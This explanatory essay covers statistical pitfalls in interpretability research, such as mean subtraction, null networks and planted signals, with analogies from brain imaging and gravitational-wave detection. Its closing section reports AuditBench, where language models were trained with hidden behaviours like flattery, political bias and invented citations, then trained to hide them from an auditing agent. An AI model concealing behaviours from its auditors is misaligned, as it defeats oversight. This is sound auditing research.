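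A small example shows both effects. In it, two equally large networks, A and B, have unrelated activity but pick up the same noise. The global signal is the average of the two measured signals, and the regression subtracts this average from each.

| Moment | A, true | B, true | Noise | A, measured | B, measured | Global signal | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
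| 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true correlation between A and B is 0. The shared noise raises it to 0.8 in the measured signals. After correction it is −1, so the networks appear to be perfect opposites. The correction removes the noise, but it also removes all the neural activity at moments 1 and 4, when the networks rose or fell together.

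The negative correlation arises because the corrected signals average zero at every moment, so when some regions are above zero, others must be below it. Opponents of the method argue that it can therefore make networks appear to oppose each other when they don't. It can also distort comparisons between groups. If patients differ from healthy people in overall brain activity, the subtraction can make particular connections appear to differ.

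Supporters can point out that two networks are the worst case. With K equally large, unrelated networks, the corrected correlation is −1/(K − 1). For seven networks it is −0.17, which is much closer to the true value of 0 than the uncorrected 0.8. Without any shared noise, however, the uncorrected correlation would already be 0 and the correction could only do harm. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of the global signal is noise and how many independent networks contribute to it, both of which differ between studies.

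A separate recording of the noise avoids the problem. If a breathing sensor had recorded the noise column in the table, regressing on that column would have restored the true values of A and B exactly. The monitor at Parkes and the 353 GHz map had the same advantage, because each measured the nuisance where it was much stronger than the signal of interest.

Interpretability researchers often subtract an average too. Suppose an analyst has equally many honest and deceptive answers, with average activations h and d, and subtracts the overall average (h + d)/2 from every activation. The two group averages become (h − d)/2 and (d − h)/2. Their cosine similarity is −1 whatever the model represents, so it doesn't show that the model treats honesty and deception as opposites.

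### Checking what was removed

In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers, who usually judge a correction by how clean the result looks, should also examine what it removed. They study electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp but also picks up eye movements, muscle activity and motion. They mix clean recordings with known artifacts so they can compare what each correction program removed with what it should have removed.

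Let x be the neural signal and a the artifact, and suppose they are uncorrelated and equally strong. Given x + a, one program returns x + 0.3a, leaving 30% of the artifact behind. Another returns 0.7x, removing all of the artifact but also 30% of the neural signal. Both errors are the same size, so a score based on total error ranks the programs equally. However, the first program removed 0.7a and the second removed a + 0.3x, so only the second removed any neural signal.

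Lam and colleagues tested nine neural-network denoisers on three kinds of artifact. They found that examining what a denoiser removed helped distinguish leftover artifact from lost brain activity. The ranking that combined all their measures broadly held on other data. Higher-ranked denoisers generally preserved more of the information needed to tell which movement a person was imagining.

An analyst can run the same check on a language model, although its activations have no known clean version. After subtracting a direction or a set of positions, the analyst can train a probe on the removed part alone. If the probe can predict the concept under study, the subtraction may have removed real information about that concept.

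### Leaving data out or changing the model

Brain researchers correct a recording after the scan. Interpretability researchers can likewise correct recorded activations after a run, or they can change the activations while the model is running. These two operations can have very different results even when they target the same token.

If an attention head puts 80% of its weight on "The" in "The film was not good", an analyst can delete the first column from the stored attention map without changing the model's answer or the other stored activations. If the analyst instead stops the running model from attending to "The", softmax spreads all of the head's weight over the other words, and the head writes five times as much into the residual stream, which changes the input to every later layer.

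PC1 bypass adds the removed component back, so it does not change the running model, whereas freezing the normalization scale during an ablation does.

Shi and colleagues tested how removing part of the massive activation from a running model affects its performance. They masked the first token's vector by setting to zero the dimensions with the largest learned weights in the normalization step. They did this before each attention block, starting after the layer where the massive activation appears. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. In one column, they applied the mask only after fine-tuning, and in the other, they also applied it during fine-tuning.

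| Share of dimensions masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask used during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Partial masking improved scores by at most half a point, while masking every dimension severely hurt the model that had not trained with the mask. Its score on PIQA, a test with two possible answers per question, fell from 80.30 to 49.44, which is about chance. With every dimension set to zero, the first token loses the key that attracted surplus attention, and the heads lose their usual way of switching off.

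Much of this damage seems to come from the sudden change, since a model trained with the full mask recovered most of the lost performance (last column). This fits the earlier finding that models trained with attention gates from the start do well with almost no sinks. Adding the gates later is harder. When Shi and colleagues did this during fine-tuning, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.61 to 49.45.

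The choice of which dimensions to mask mattered more than weakening the token. Masking the dimensions with the largest activations reduced the PIQA score to 49.24, and masking random dimensions reduced it to 56.02. It is uncertain whether the successful method helps models other than Qwen. Adding the mask to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without further training slightly lowered all five scores.

XSTest measures whether a model needlessly refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned for safety, masking half of the first token's dimensions at a single layer raised the XSTest score from 66.22 to 73.78, and masking all of them raised it to 79.78. The score on a test of compliance with harmful requests hardly changed. The first token therefore affects how often this model refuses, even though it has almost no content of its own. A safety auditor who suppressed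 its massive activation to get cleaner features would be examining a model with different refusal behaviour.

### Features that looked like defects

Sparse autoencoders should produce features that are active on few tokens. In practice, some features are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense features are hard to interpret, and some researchers regarded them as a training defect and added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether the defect was real. (This is a different group from the one behind *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.)

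One study trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the directions that its dense features span, and removed those directions from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on the remaining activations learned almost no dense features, though they should have reappeared if training alone produced them. As a control, the study instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, and the new SAE still learned dense ones. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The control matched the number of features but perhaps not the amount of variance removed, so it does not rule out every alternative explanation.

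The geometry of SAE features explains part of their density. A feature cannot have a negative activation, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two features pointing in opposite directions. If the quantity is above zero on 60% of tokens and below zero on the rest, one feature is active 60% of the time and the other 40%. Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of two features' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. Exact opposites have a similarity of −1 for both, so they score 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with another feature.

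As with BICEP2, a signal shown to be real still has to be identified, so Sun and colleagues looked for what the dense features do. In early layers they found features that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others that separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. Features that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. A model always needs such information to predict the next word, so it makes sense that these features are active so often. In the last layer, about 20% of the dense features raise or lower the scores of words that begin with a particular letter.

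Another 40% of the dense features in layer 25 point partly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. One opposing pair of these features closely tracks the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing the pair's direction from the residual stream lowered the entropy, and freezing the normalization scale substantially reduced this effect. The pair therefore seems to belong to the same mechanism as the entropy neurons. Some other features in this group hardly changed the entropy.

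Some dense features in the middle layers seem to change their meaning with the text. An opposing pair of features separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards one side of the pair and asked a language model judge which side the continuation matched. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. A fixed label for such a feature would be wrong most of the time, but the feature still influences what the model writes.

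The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, mostly in one model, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. One opposing pair in each layer mainly reconstructs PC1, and they could not interpret it. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not remove such pairs. An analyst who filters out all features active on more than 10% of tokens would discard this probable nuisance along with the pair that tracks the model's uncertainty.

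## Would the method find the same thing where there is nothing to find?

Retraining an SAE without the directions of its dense features was a way to check whether the training procedure was producing those features by itself. A null test applies the same kind of check to a whole analysis. The researcher takes a null model, a version of the system in which the claimed structure cannot exist, and runs the same pipeline on it to see what results it gives. Neuroimagers and physicists have long relied on such tests, and have found that a null can contain unexpected structure.

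### A dead salmon and three million invented experiments

The dead salmon is the best-known null model in brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned the fish while a projector showed 48 photographs. They tested every voxel, a small block of tissue, for a difference between the photograph and rest periods. With a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum of three neighbouring voxels, they found one active cluster in the brain cavity and another in the spinal column.

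A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no effect. A typical brain scan contains 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of 0.001 lets through about 130 by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 0.05 by 130,000 gives a new threshold of about 0.0000004, which keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive, below 5%. That is stricter than necessary for brain scans, because neighbouring voxels carry similar signals, so the tests are not independent.

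Bennett and colleagues also used two milder corrections. One controls the family-wise error rate but accounts for the smoothness of the image. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Neither correction left any active voxels, even when the researchers relaxed both limits from 5% to 25%. Such corrections were already standard in the software, yet 67 of 260 relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not use them.

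A dead fish is an easy null because it has no pulse and does not breathe or move, so a correction that works on it could still fail on a living person. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used scans of healthy volunteers at rest, which are a harder null. They made up the timing of a task, analyzed the scans as if the volunteers had performed it, and repeated this for three million randomly composed group analyses. Nobody had done any task, so they counted every significant result as a false positive.

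The main problem was with clusterwise inference, in which the software marks all voxels that pass a first threshold and then tests whether any connected group of them is larger than chance would produce. With a first threshold of p = 0.01, the family-wise error rate was 50% or more instead of 5%. With p = 0.001, it was much lower but still nearly always above 5%. The standard formulas assume that the similarity between voxels falls off quickly with distance and that the image is equally smooth everywhere, and real scans violate both assumptions. A permutation test, which works out the chance distribution by reshuffling the data, mostly stayed at 5%.

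Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the method fails only when the first threshold is lenient, and that theorists already knew this. The two sides agree on where the failure is severe, but disagree on whether the stricter threshold removes it or only reduces it.

The original article also overstated its reach by implying that the problem affected all 40,000 published studies of this type. One of its authors, in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), worked out a smaller number:

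40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The factors in the estimate are the shares of studies that contain original data, correct for multiple tests, use clusters, and use a first threshold of 0.01 or more lenient. Even 3,600 may overstate the number of wrong findings, because a strong effect would survive a better analysis. By the same estimate, about 13,000 studies made no correction for multiple tests. The journal at first declined to print a correction to the paper, on the grounds that it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

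Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, revised the number again, to about 2,500 of 23,000 studies, and found that real structure in their supposedly empty data had caused some of the permutation test's excess false positives. The excess appeared when the test checked whether one group's average response differed from zero, especially with scans from Oulu in Finland. Maps of the false clusters pointed to a large vein at the top of the head, whose signal happened to correlate with the invented task in many volunteers. The vein signal cancelled out when the test compared two groups. For single groups, the error rate in the Oulu data reached the intended 5% only after the team retrained a noise-removal program on hand-labelled examples from that site.

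### Shifting the clock

LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, has no equivalent of a dead salmon because physicists cannot shield its detectors from those waves. Its two detectors are about 3,000 km apart, so a gravitational wave, which travels at the speed of light, reaches the second within about 10 milliseconds of the first. To measure how often noise alone produces a match within that interval, physicists shift one detector's data by more than 10 milliseconds and search again. Any match between the shifted records is accidental. Each additional shift, called a time slide, provides another stretch of data without real matches, so 1,000 shifts of a 16-day record provide nearly 44 years of data.

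Time slides keep every glitch in each detector's data and remove only the time alignment between the two detectors. This makes the null realistic, but it leaves out false alarms that have a shared cause. If a magnetic disturbance hits both detectors at once, shifting the data separates the two traces, and the disturbance no longer counts toward the estimated false alarm rate.

Shuffling the labels of a probe's training data works the same way. It leaves the activations unchanged and breaks only their link to the labels. Researchers can also randomize the network itself.

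### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One random version was the model before its first training step. In another, they replaced all the trained model's weights with random numbers, and in a third they replaced all the weights except the embeddings. They used 100 million tokens of web text to train each SAE.

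They then scored automatic descriptions of 100 features from each SAE with two tests. In many settings, the scores and reconstruction quality were similar for random and trained models. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change this pattern.

The description scores also did not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. For the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with few features, only four of them active on each token, reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard one, but its features got about the same description scores.

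Random networks can produce features that are easy to describe because they do not erase the text. Even if the vector for a token is random, it is the same vector every time the token appears. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero entries (for example, which words are present) and D holds one direction for each entry. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

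Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but z is the same sparse list, and an SAE can recover parts of it. Real layers are not linear, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks preserved sparse structure and perhaps increased it.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with all its weights random, one feature was active on the token "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description was about nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. The feature is real in that it reliably detects a token, but the network never learned it, and it does not have the meaning in the description.

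One measure did distinguish the trained network from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the tokens on which it was most active. A feature that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the random networks, features with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. The trained network also had features that fitted their descriptions despite being active on many different tokens, as one would expect of a feature for an abstract idea. Averaging over all features hides them. The measure is preliminary, but it shows differences between the trained and random networks that the usual scores do not capture. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but similar scores for trained and random networks do not mean that it has found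 nothing.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A different null keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three variants of this kind. The frozen-decoder SAE has random feature directions that never change during training. The soft-frozen-decoder SAE lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The frozen-encoder SAE keeps the random weights that determine how strongly each input excites each feature, and learns only the activation thresholds and the feature directions.

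The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The design has 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active on each token. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five features most relevant to a concept. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

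| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too generous to the baselines, because it uses the best one for each measure. The frozen decoder comes close in probing with one feature but does badly in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well in editing and worse in probing. Across two models, three layers and several designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 in probing with one feature and 20 of 30 in editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining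 comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost exactly at right angles to any particular feature direction f. The SAE can still move the direction to

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f,

which satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a constrained direction has practically no chance of matching a given feature almost exactly, which is true, but a similarity of 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

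Both decoder baselines also learn their encoders freely, so training still shapes when each feature is active, which is what the descriptions try to capture. The soft-frozen SAE's average description score is therefore unsurprisingly close to that of the fully trained SAE (0.88 compared with 0.90). The frozen encoder is the stricter null for testing descriptions, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

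The number of its features partly explains why any of them did so well. Of 73,728 random directions, the closest to any chosen concept has a cosine similarity with it of about 0.09, more than four times the typical value. Picking the most relevant feature from a large dictionary is a multiple-comparisons problem, like picking the most active voxel in an fMRI scan of a dead salmon.

The baselines are most useful for judging the tests. In layer 19 of the same model, every SAE in the comparison had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.52, whether its parts were random or trained, so the editing score from that layer is almost useless for judging an SAE's quality.

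### From a comparison to a test

Researchers had already found this problem with probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes read out linguistic information with high accuracy from randomized networks. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a remedy. They gave every word a random label, so that "run" might always belong to category 7, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. By this standard, a probe that scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task is better evidence than one that scores 97% and 93%.

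*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such comparisons into a formal test. The researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculates it for the trained network. They then create B null networks, apply the identical method to each, and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1).

The formula counts the trained network as one more draw. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). The added 1 also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of null networks could justify. These probabilities are correct only if the null networks get the same treatment as the trained one, so a researcher who tunes the probe on the trained network must also tune it on every null network.

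The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 null networks.

For sentiment, a probe used the average activation over a film review to predict whether the review was positive or negative. The trained model was BERT, and the null networks were copies of BERT with new random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer did their performance differ significantly from that of probes on the random networks. Random networks can do well on this task because the average of random but fixed word vectors still records roughly which words a review contains, and words such as "wonderful" and "awful" are strong clues to sentiment. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in later layers, so a test with more reviews might find a significant difference.

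The probe labelled individual words by part of speech, such as noun or verb. When the baseline was always guessing the most common label, BERT appeared to represent parts of speech in every layer, but only the middle layers stood out against random networks. The other layers do contain the information, but much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

In the geography experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The null networks kept the trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else. The score was R², the share of the variation in location that the probe explains. The embeddings alone scored about 0.45. In the null networks, the score fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, while in the trained network it stayed slightly higher. By the final layers the gap was about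 25 standard deviations of the null scores, so the trained layers do contribute something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest, because the embeddings already contain most of the location information.

### How many null networks are enough?

The number of null networks limits how small p can be. With 20 of them, even a trained network that beats them all gets p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

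This is enough for one test, but researchers often probe every layer. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers, a layer's result is significant only if p ≤ 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest possible p-value with B null networks is 1/(B + 1), so the researcher needs at least 239 of them. With the 100 used in the BERT experiments, the smallest corrected value would be 12/101, or about 0.12, so no layer could pass, however strong its result. The middle layers' advantage in the part-of-speech task is therefore significant only if each layer is treated as a separate question, without the correction.

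A solution that needs less compute is to record the highest score that each null network reaches in any layer and compare these maxima with the trained network's highest score. Because each null maximum is also taken over 12 layers, no further correction is necessary, and 20 null networks are again enough. If some layers tend to score higher than others, the researcher should first express each score relative to the null average and spread for its layer. The result supports the claim that some layer beats the null. An individual layer counts as significant only if its own score exceeds nearly all of the null maxima.

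If a researcher tries every combination of 12 layers, five ways of averaging and four prompt sets and reports the best result, the researcher also has to try all 240 combinations on the null networks.

### Which null, and what passing it leaves open

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several nulls and recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each tests something different.

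| Null | What it keeps | What it removes | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The link between activations and labels | The activations contain information about the labels |
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Everything the network learned | Training made the information easier to read out |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the network learned about single tokens | What the layers learned | The layers add to what the embeddings hold |
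| One block random | The rest of the trained network | What that block learned | The result depends on that block |
| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by then | Later training | Later training strengthened the result |

The sentiment experiment shows how much the choice of null matters. With shuffled labels as the null, a copy of BERT with random weights would probably pass the test, because its activations contain information about which words a review uses. A researcher could then report a "significant" representation of sentiment in a network that has learned nothing. The same issue arises for steering, where researchers often use random directions as the null.

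Some nulls can't test a given method. For example, randomly rotating all the activations takes little compute, but it can't test a standard linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match and will give the same score. Rotation is a suitable null for claims about individual neurons, because it mixes every neuron with all the others.

A network with random weights also lacks nuisance structure that develops during training, probably including attention sinks and massive activations. If one of these produced a result in the trained model, the result would disappear in the random networks and so pass the test. For example, massive activations inflate the variance-explained score of an SAE trained on Qwen, so that SAE might easily beat one trained on a random network without having better features. A partly trained network with strong sinks would be a harder null to beat in this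 case.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test a low bar, mainly because the test cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network. An input X is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing B leaves the output unchanged, so A seems to be the whole circuit. Removing A also leaves the output unchanged, so B seems to be the whole circuit too. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, and all three could easily outperform random networks.

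The researcher can settle the matter by intervening on A and B separately. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which would not happen if the circuit were {B} alone. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains. More null networks would not settle the matter, nor would a preference for small circuits, because A and B are interchangeable. In this example the researcher knows which interventions to try, but finding the right ones is an unsolved problem in a large network, where backup pathways may be active only on some inputs.

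## Can the pipeline recover a signal that was planted in it?

Tests on null networks measure false alarms, or how often a pipeline reports structure that is not there. A pipeline that never reported anything would pass every such test, so when an auditor reports no sign of a hidden behaviour, the reader also needs the detection rate, the share of real signals that the pipeline finds. Researchers measure this rate by planting signals and counting how many the pipeline recovers.

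Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% expectation that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the pipeline raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. If the pipeline finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour is there anyway is

0.2 · (1 − d) / [0.2 · (1 − d) + 0.8 · 0.95],

where d is the detection rate. With d = 0.9 the probability falls from 20% to 2.6%, but with d = 0.2 it only falls to 17%. The false alarm rate is the same in both cases, so no null test could tell the auditor which one applies.

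### Signals planted in LIGO

LIGO's first-generation detectors ran until 2010 without finding a gravitational wave, so the physicists had to show that they would have noticed one. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker et al., 2016) describes how the current detectors are tested. In a hardware injection, a laser moves one of the mirrors much as a passing wave would. The simulated signal then passes through the instrument and every stage of the analysis. In a software injection, the analyst adds the signal to recorded data, which doesn't test the instrument but allows many more trials.

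After each of LIGO's first two confirmed detections, the team injected ten signals that resembled it. A search that compares the data with predicted waveforms found 19 of the 20. The missed signal had an expected strength of 6 in one detector, where the threshold was 5.5, and noise pushed it below that. Among searches for bursts of unknown shape, one found 28 of 34 injections resembling the first event, but the burst searches found only one of the ten resembling the second, weaker event. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular pipeline and type of signal.

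The best-known test was blind. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* explains that a few members had permission to add signals secretly and record them in a sealed envelope. On 16 September 2010 the detectors registered what looked like two merging stars or black holes. The analysts knew the signal might be planted but treated it as real. They alerted telescopes, estimated that noise would produce such an event once in 7,000 years, and wrote and approved a paper announcing the discovery. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

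The test also exposed two faults in the injection software, an outdated waveform model and a sign error at one detector. These had made the analysts mistake a neutron star for a black hole and place the source in the wrong part of the sky.

In an earlier blind test, data cleaning removed the planted signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an injection made while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Livingston detector. The team excluded data from such periods, so its main list of events did not include the signal. The signal stood out when they checked the excluded data, but by then they had learned about the injection. An interpretability pipeline that discards special tokens or very long activation vectors could lose a signal in the same way, and researchers will notice only if they plant the signal before filtering.

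Researchers also need to keep good records of the signals they plant. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, reanalysed LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 and found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars in June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce an event this significant about once in a billion years. But the event was a planted signal that was missing from every list, and they identified it from a recording of the signal that drove one of the mirrors.

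Detection rates turn a failure to find anything into a measurement. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, removed the 2010 injection from the data and had no detections left. They then added many simulated mergers in software and counted the share that the search found at each distance. This gives the volume of space V that the search effectively covered during the observing time T. If mergers occur at a rate R per unit of volume and time, the expected number of detections is RVT, and the chance of having none is e^(−RVT). In the simplest version of the calculation, the data exclude at 90% confidence any rate above

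R = 2.303 / (VT).

If the search had found half as many of the simulated signals at every distance, V would be half as large and the limit twice as high.

Advanced LIGO had no plans for further blind injections when Biwer and colleagues wrote, but it still uses injections that analysts are told about. *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers* (2026) describes these as a routine requirement in searches for the steady gravitational waves that spinning neutron stars should emit.

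### Phantoms and simulated brain activity

Hospitals test MRI scanners with a phantom, an object with known contents. One standard phantom is a plastic cylinder filled with salt solution. It contains rows of holes 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 mm across, and the operator checks which rows the scanner can resolve. Like the dead salmon, a phantom is an easier test than a living person.

Researchers can test software that analyzes brain activity by adding a simulated response to scans of people at rest, such as a 1% rise in the signal from one region at chosen times. They count how often the software finds the response, and repeat the test with weaker responses until the software fails to detect them. Like LIGO's software injections, this method keeps the real noise but bypasses the instrument.

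### What 30 successes establish

Suppose a pipeline finds all 30 of the signals planted in it. If its true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^30. A pipeline that misses 5% of signals would still find all 30 about 21% of the time. The largest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − m)^30 = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

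A perfect score on 30 signals is therefore consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take 299 signals without a miss. By the same reasoning, LIGO's result of 19 out of 20 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 22%, which is one reason to estimate the detection rate from large numbers of software injections.

The trials must also be independent. If the 30 test models cover only ten behaviours, each trained in three ways, the three results for each behaviour will probably be similar. In the worst case there are effectively ten trials, and the limit rises to 26%.

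### Programs and features with known answers

Interpretability's closest counterpart to a phantom is a transformer that runs a program the researcher wrote. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, converts short programs into transformer weights, such as a program that counts how often each token occurs in the input. Because the researcher knows which components carry out each step, they can check whether a method for finding circuits identifies those components. But the compiler gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, whereas trained models seem to pack many features into overlapping directions, so success on a compiled model mainly shows that the method works under easy conditions.

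In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made synthetic activations with this overlap. They generated 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Each activation is the sum of about 34 active features and a constant. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a more general feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on these activations, then paired each SAE's directions with true ones and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

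SAEs could reconstruct the activations well without recovering the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly choose the feature that best fits the unexplained part of the activation, did this partly by exploiting the overlap between directions. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested subsets of the features must each reconstruct the activation, recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction. No design recovered them perfectly.

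Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test. The data follow the assumption behind SAEs exactly, so a design that fails here is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence, partly because the synthetic activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so they contain nothing like the massive activations that distort SAEs in Qwen or GPT-2.

Researchers can also use known features to test the benchmarks that compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines a score called spurious correlation removal. To compute it, a researcher trains a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is male, removes the N features most closely linked to gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Among synthetic SAEs of known quality, the better ones tended to score worse when N was large. On a real model, Gemma-2-2B,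 the score with N = 500 fell as the SAEs trained. Synthetic data cannot test automatic descriptions of features, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words.

### AuditBench: models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model and see whether an auditor finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety.

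The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal the behaviour. One method used only examples of good concealment, and a stronger one also used confessions as examples to avoid. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gave four models for each behaviour.

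The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave ten guesses, and a language-model judge counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and set of tools.

Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations. Three of the black-box tools change how the model produces text. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling has the model write the user's next message. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes many varied inputs for the agent.

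| Tool | Type | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5 |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling | Black-box | 34.5–35.0 |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3 |

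The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped most on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, where the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, the success rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. On models with the stronger concealment training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

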